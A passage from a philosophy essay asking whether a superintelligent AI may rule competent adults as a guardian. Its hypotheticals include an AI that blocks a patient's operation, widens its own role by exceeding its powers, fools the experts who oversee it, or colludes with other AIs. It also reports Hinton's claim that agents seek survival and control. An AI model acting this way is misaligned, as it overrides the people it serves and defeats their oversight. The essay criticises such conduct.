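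The AI could teach Clara to judge loans for herself, which would make it more like a parent than a slave-owner. But she could learn the same things from an AI tutor with no power over her bank account. Parents need some power to educate a child because many young children don't want to study, whereas an adult can choose to take a course.

Parental power ends when the child grows up, and a time limit might end an AI guardian's power instead. Rome sometimes appointed a dictator for up to six months. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that such men lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them for refusing. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar had an army and became dictator for life. A time limit on an AI's power would likewise depend on whether anyone could enforce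 it.

### Does a big enough gap justify a guardian?

The best argument for an AI guardian is the usual one for letting adults rule children, that they know much better. Maya's father may overrule her about a vaccine because he understands measles and she doesn't. A superintelligent AI might understand the restaurant trade better than Clara by just as wide a margin. If a gap that wide justifies his authority, it would seem to justify the AI's too. Pointing out that Clara is an adult doesn't answer this argument, because adults base their claim to authority over children on being more capable.

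*Children’s Capacities and Paternalism* (Godwin, 2020) describes two adults and two children whose diet endangers their health. One adult and one child would change it after reading an educational web page. The other two would change it only under mild coercion. If coercion is justified by a person's inability to look after themselves, anyone willing to coerce the child who can't manage alone should be equally willing to coerce the adult who can't. Compared with a superintelligence, most of us would resemble that adult in some part of our lives, such as drinking, saving for a pension or choosing a partner.

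The argument also has a political version. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers the suggestion that "superenhanced" beings could set up institutions too sophisticated for ordinary humans to take part in. Adults already do this to children, who can't vote and mostly couldn't follow a budget debate.

### Wikler on relative competence and thresholds

The philosopher Daniel Wikler discussed the problem in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), long before anyone applied it to AI. He asked why people of average intelligence may restrict the rights of adults with mild intellectual disabilities, when they would be outraged if geniuses did the same to them.

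If competence is relative, it depends on how far a person falls short of others, and the average person has little argument against a genius who claims authority over them. But competence may instead be a threshold, which anyone who can handle the demands of ordinary life meets. On this view, far exceeding the threshold doesn't give anyone more authority. For example, someone who can drive safely to work doesn't need a chauffeur just because a racing driver would drive better.

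Suppose, using invented scores, that deciding about a loan takes 50 points of understanding. Maya has 10, Clara has 60 and the AI has 1,000. If a gap of 40 points were enough to justify a guardian, Clara could decide for Maya, and the AI could decide for Clara. The AI's claim would be far stronger than Clara's, since it is 940 points ahead of her and she is only 50 ahead of Maya. If a guardian is instead justified only for someone who scores below 50, Maya needs one and Clara doesn't, however high the AI scores.

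Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, thinks a "competence gap" can justify interfering with someone, as it does with young children, but probably only if that person also falls below some threshold of competence. Being better at making choices doesn't entitle anyone to take over a competent person's choices. The gap still matters below the threshold, because a guardian as confused as the child couldn't help her.

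Joel Feinberg also preferred a threshold. According to *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), he held that a person just above it may rule himself badly but still has the right to do so. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) compares people with countries. A region with home rule runs its own affairs, but the central government can take that privilege back. A sovereign state governs itself by right, and keeps that right even if its neighbours are better at governing. The comparison suits republicans well. If the AI let Clara make all her own decisions but could stop her at any time, she would have home rule over her life but not sovereignty.

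### What if life gets harder?

A threshold protects Clara only while she stays above it, and Wikler saw that other people can affect whether she does. In a later book chapter, which Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes at length, he observes that some people with mild disabilities manage well on certain farms but not in the city, because the cleverer majority has arranged city life to suit itself. If many people enhanced their intellects and rearranged society again, the rest of us might become incompetent too. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away our rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes."

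An AI could do this to Clara without harming her mind. If it ran the banks and wrote every loan agreement as a nine-thousand-page document for other machines to read, deciding about a loan might require 500 points instead of 50. Clara would then fall below the threshold, and the AI could offer to decide for her.

This is the most serious objection to relying on a fixed threshold. The best reply is that whoever made the agreements unreadable owes Clara a readable version, not a guardian. If a town replaced its ramps with stairs, that wouldn't show that people in wheelchairs need someone to carry them. An AI that can write nine thousand pages can also explain them in one, so the ability that seems to make it a good guardian also makes a guardian less necessary. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) offers a different reply to Wikler, based on classical liberalism.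 It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but defends ordinary people against the same treatment by the enhanced.

Another objection is that the threshold shouldn't be the same for every decision. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (Roberts 2017) argues that people earn a right to be left alone by showing that they can acquire knowledge, reason about means and ends, and form and revise a plan of life. The riskier the decision, the stronger these abilities must be. *Competence and Paternalism* (2002) argues against such sliding scales. An AI guardian would add a new worry about them, because it might notice dangers nobody else could see and so raise the standard for almost everything Clara did.

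den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would drop the threshold. He says that in practice we weigh several things together:

- how much harm the decision would do;
- how important it is by the person's own values;
- how far overruling her would infringe her autonomy;
- how able she is to decide.

He is probably right about what doctors do when a patient makes an alarming choice. On his view, the AI could sometimes be justified in overriding Clara's choice if the harm were great enough, but predicting the harm correctly wouldn't be sufficient, because her values and autonomy count too. But someone has to weigh these considerations, and if the AI does it, Clara keeps her freedom only as long as the AI decides in her favour. The same is true of a threshold if the AI both sets it and judges whether it has been met.

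The threshold also protects personal choices better than political ones, because a person can be capable of running her own life without being good at running a country. Estlund argues that political decisions affect everybody, so a right to make one's own mistakes doesn't obviously include a right to make them with a vote. He thinks democrats owe an answer to anyone who proposes giving wiser people more power, and he thinks they have one. Part of the answer may be that no citizen in a democracy has any legal power over another that the other doesn't have in return. The AI would have power over everyone without anyone having the same power over it.

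### Dahl on guardians who know best

The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the best-known modern criticism of rule by the wise, which he called guardianship and traced to Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he accepted that adults must govern children, but denied that this gives any group of adults a claim to govern other adults.

Guardians would need to understand what is good for people, have the technical knowledge to bring it about, and be virtuous enough to do so instead of serving their own interests. Dahl thought it practically impossible to find such people and keep them that way. Technical knowledge also can't settle the hardest questions. An expert on nuclear weapons may know how many people a strike would kill, but can't work out from that how many deaths would be worth risking, or for what.

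Dahl also answered the familiar comparison between rulers and doctors. We let doctors decide many things because they know more than we do, but we can reject their advice or find another doctor. We delegate decisions to them without giving up control, whereas guardians want power that nobody could take back.

A superintelligence might escape part of this criticism because, as Rost notes, it might have knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. It might also understand what is good for people. But people would still have to find out whether it was virtuous, which is harder when they can't follow its reasoning. And knowing best wouldn't by itself give it a right to rule. Assuming that it would is what Rost, following Estlund, calls the expert/boss fallacy.

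An example from *Identity Threat* illustrates the fallacy. Tina is better than Ursula at choosing what and where to study, and intervenes in Ursula's choice. Ursula may admit that Tina would choose better and still resent the intervention, because it is Ursula's education. Her complaint can be justified even if Tina has made no mistake, and it would be just as justified if Tina were cleverer.

### Who would oversee the AI?

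Judges, doctors and teachers partly supervise Maya's parents, so she doesn't have to. They are about as clever as her parents and can call on the police. No one is in a comparable position to supervise a superintelligence, and its overseers would be the same people it had power over.

Rost proposes six requirements for any AI that helps to govern:

- **Legitimacy:** citizens can understand and accept its reasons.
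- **Accountability:** it has to explain itself, and someone can penalise it.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** they can effectively contest what it does.
- **Subsidiarity:** it decides only what people can't decide well at a lower level.
- **Resilience:** everything else keeps working if it fails.

Rost first applies legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to human institutions. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a different one, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. Rost argues that when an AI is far more capable than everyone overseeing it, all three fail together, because each depends on people's ability to judge for themselves what the AI is doing.

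Suppose a court, a parliament and a newspaper each miss one abuse of power in five. If they work independently, all three will miss only one in 125. But if they all rely on the same experts, and the AI can fool those experts one time in five, all three will miss one abuse in five, and the country will be no better protected by three institutions than by one.

Rost also describes how the AI's role could expand without a coup. Legislators might put it in charge of hospitals because it had run the banks well. It might exceed its powers in an epidemic and receive permission afterwards. Or it might correctly conclude that it couldn't manage hospitals without also managing food. Citizens could agree to each of these steps without any of them having voted for the guardian that results.

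The weak can sometimes check the strong, because judging a result often takes less ability than producing it. People who couldn't design a bridge can still see that one has collapsed. Rost allows for this, suggesting that an AI's role might have to be limited to areas where people can judge it by its results. That would work much better for road repairs than for population policy, whose effects appear over fifty years, during which the AI could explain them away. Rost thinks that non-domination under a permanent gap in ability needs new theory and not just better institutions. The older republican remedy of not handing over the power seems more useful for Clara.

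### Several AIs

If people can't check a superintelligence, perhaps another one can. Gheaus wants to end parents' monopoly of care by giving a child other adults to rely on, and Rost suggests any workable scheme would probably need several AIs checking one another.

As with godparents, each AI should be able to help Clara without being able to forbid anything. Three AIs running competing banks would therefore suit her much better than three that all had to approve her loan. The AIs would also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Three copies of one system, or three systems that learned from much the same data, might share a blind spot and confirm each other's mistakes.

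The AIs might also gain more from agreeing with one another than from protecting us. In the eighteenth century Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, whose frequent rivalry might have protected it, but they found it easier to divide the country among themselves, and by 1795 nothing was left. People who relied on a balance between AIs would be in a similar position unless they had some power of their own. Several AIs are still safer than one, because a plot among them could fail or one of them could expose it. But Clara would be depending on their disagreements, which she couldn't control.

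### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has proposed something close to an AI parent. According to Fortune (2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that intelligent AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control, so he thought it hopeless to try to keep them submissive. He said developers should instead give them something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," another Fortune article (2025) quotes him as saying. A baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

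A baby can influence its mother but can't dismiss her. When Maya's brother cries at three in the morning, his mother gets up whether she wants to or not, but she decides what the crying means and what to do about it. If he screams at a needle, she can hold him still. His influence also depends on her continuing to care. Some mothers neglect their babies, and then other adults have to step in, because a baby can do nothing more than cry.

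According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton prefers a mother to an assistant as a model for AI because people can sack an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". A republican would prefer the assistant for the same reason. Hinton's comparison also leaves out that grown children, though they can't fire their mothers, can move out and stop taking their advice.

His best defence of maternal AI is that we won't have a choice. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." If those were the only two possibilities, anyone would choose the parent, just as a slave who couldn't escape would choose a kind master over a murderous one. Maternal AI would be sensible to want in that emergency, but we still wouldn't be free under it, and the defence gives nobody a reason to create the emergency.

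A writer at TechCentral.ie calls the proposal sexist because it assumes that caring and self-sacrifice are feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, though Hinton could say "parent" and keep the argument. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that this was the wrong way to frame the matter and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is closer to the republican one, since babies have very little agency to preserve. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that the proposal also led to an argument with cognitive scientists that year about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. If AI is only a tool, it may have no instincts for anyone to shape.

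Hinton has doubts of his own. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that present AIs are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal we give them, not with our well-being. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he told a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that could rewrite their own code. If an AI mother could edit its feelings for us, as a human mother can't edit hers for her child, its care would last only as long as it chose.

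### Clara's operation

In the years after opening her restaurant, Clara develops a tremor in her right hand. It isn't dangerous, but she can no longer do fine work with a knife. A surgeon is willing to put an electrode into her brain to steady the hand. The AI studies her scans and predicts, more accurately than the surgeon could, that of 100 patients like her, 74 would end up with steady hands, 20 would see no change and 6 would have a serious stroke. (These figures are invented.) Clara understands the prediction and wants the operation.

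Suppose the AI controls the hospitals and blocks Clara's operation. It has scored her possible futures out of 100, giving 80 to life with the tremor, 84 to life with steady hands and 20 to life after a stroke. The first two scores are close because most people get used to a tremor. On these scores the operation is worth about 79 on average, slightly less than leaving the hand alone. But Clara has cooked since she was sixteen, and would give steady hands 95. On her scores the operation is worth about 87. She and the AI agree about every medical fact, so its better medical knowledge can't settle the dispute.

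A cleverer AI might ask Clara about cooking and change its score. It might also correctly predict that she would stop minding the tremor within two years. Even then, she is well above any reasonable threshold, because she understands the risks and can say why she would take them. Godwin points out that adults' right to refuse treatment can't depend on their choosing best, since the right matters precisely when doctors think they are choosing badly. Clara is asking for treatment, not refusing it, and no surgeon has to operate against their own judgement. But if one surgeon turned her down, she could ask another. The AI has taken that option away, because it controls every hospital and has overruled a willing surgeon.

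Suppose the AI can only advise her. It tells her about the 6 strokes, shows her the scan, suggests a drug to try first and mentions that people often get used to a tremor. A good supporter does much the same for a disabled adult, and the advice may change more minds than Clara expects. If 70 of the 100 patients cancelled after hearing it, about 22 of the 30 who went ahead would get steady hands and about 2 would have a stroke.

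An AI that blocked all 100 operations would have prevented those two strokes, and anyone who prefers the adviser has to accept that. In the adviser's favour, 22 people have steady hands and all 100 made the decision themselves. The adviser's predictions are also easier to check. If 10 of the 30 had strokes, everyone would know the predictions were wrong, but if the AI blocked every operation it thought too dangerous, nobody would find out whether it was right.

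Advice can turn into control, however. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a computer program's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending, but could not let it determine the sentence. Rost observes that this works while judges can still think for themselves, and doubts whether it would survive a much larger gap in ability between people and machines. Clara's surgeon might be afraid to operate against the AI's advice, or her insurer might refuse to pay. The AI would then be deciding for her again, though officially it only gave advice.

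The AI could also steer the patient by describing the risk of a stroke vividly and the prospect of steady hands in a single line, which Pettit would count as interference if it misrepresented her options. A second opinion from a doctor, or from an AI built by a different company, would help. So would keeping the AI that advises patients separate from the one that runs the hospital. The surgeon would also need legal protection for operating on a patient who had understood the AI's advice and decided against it.
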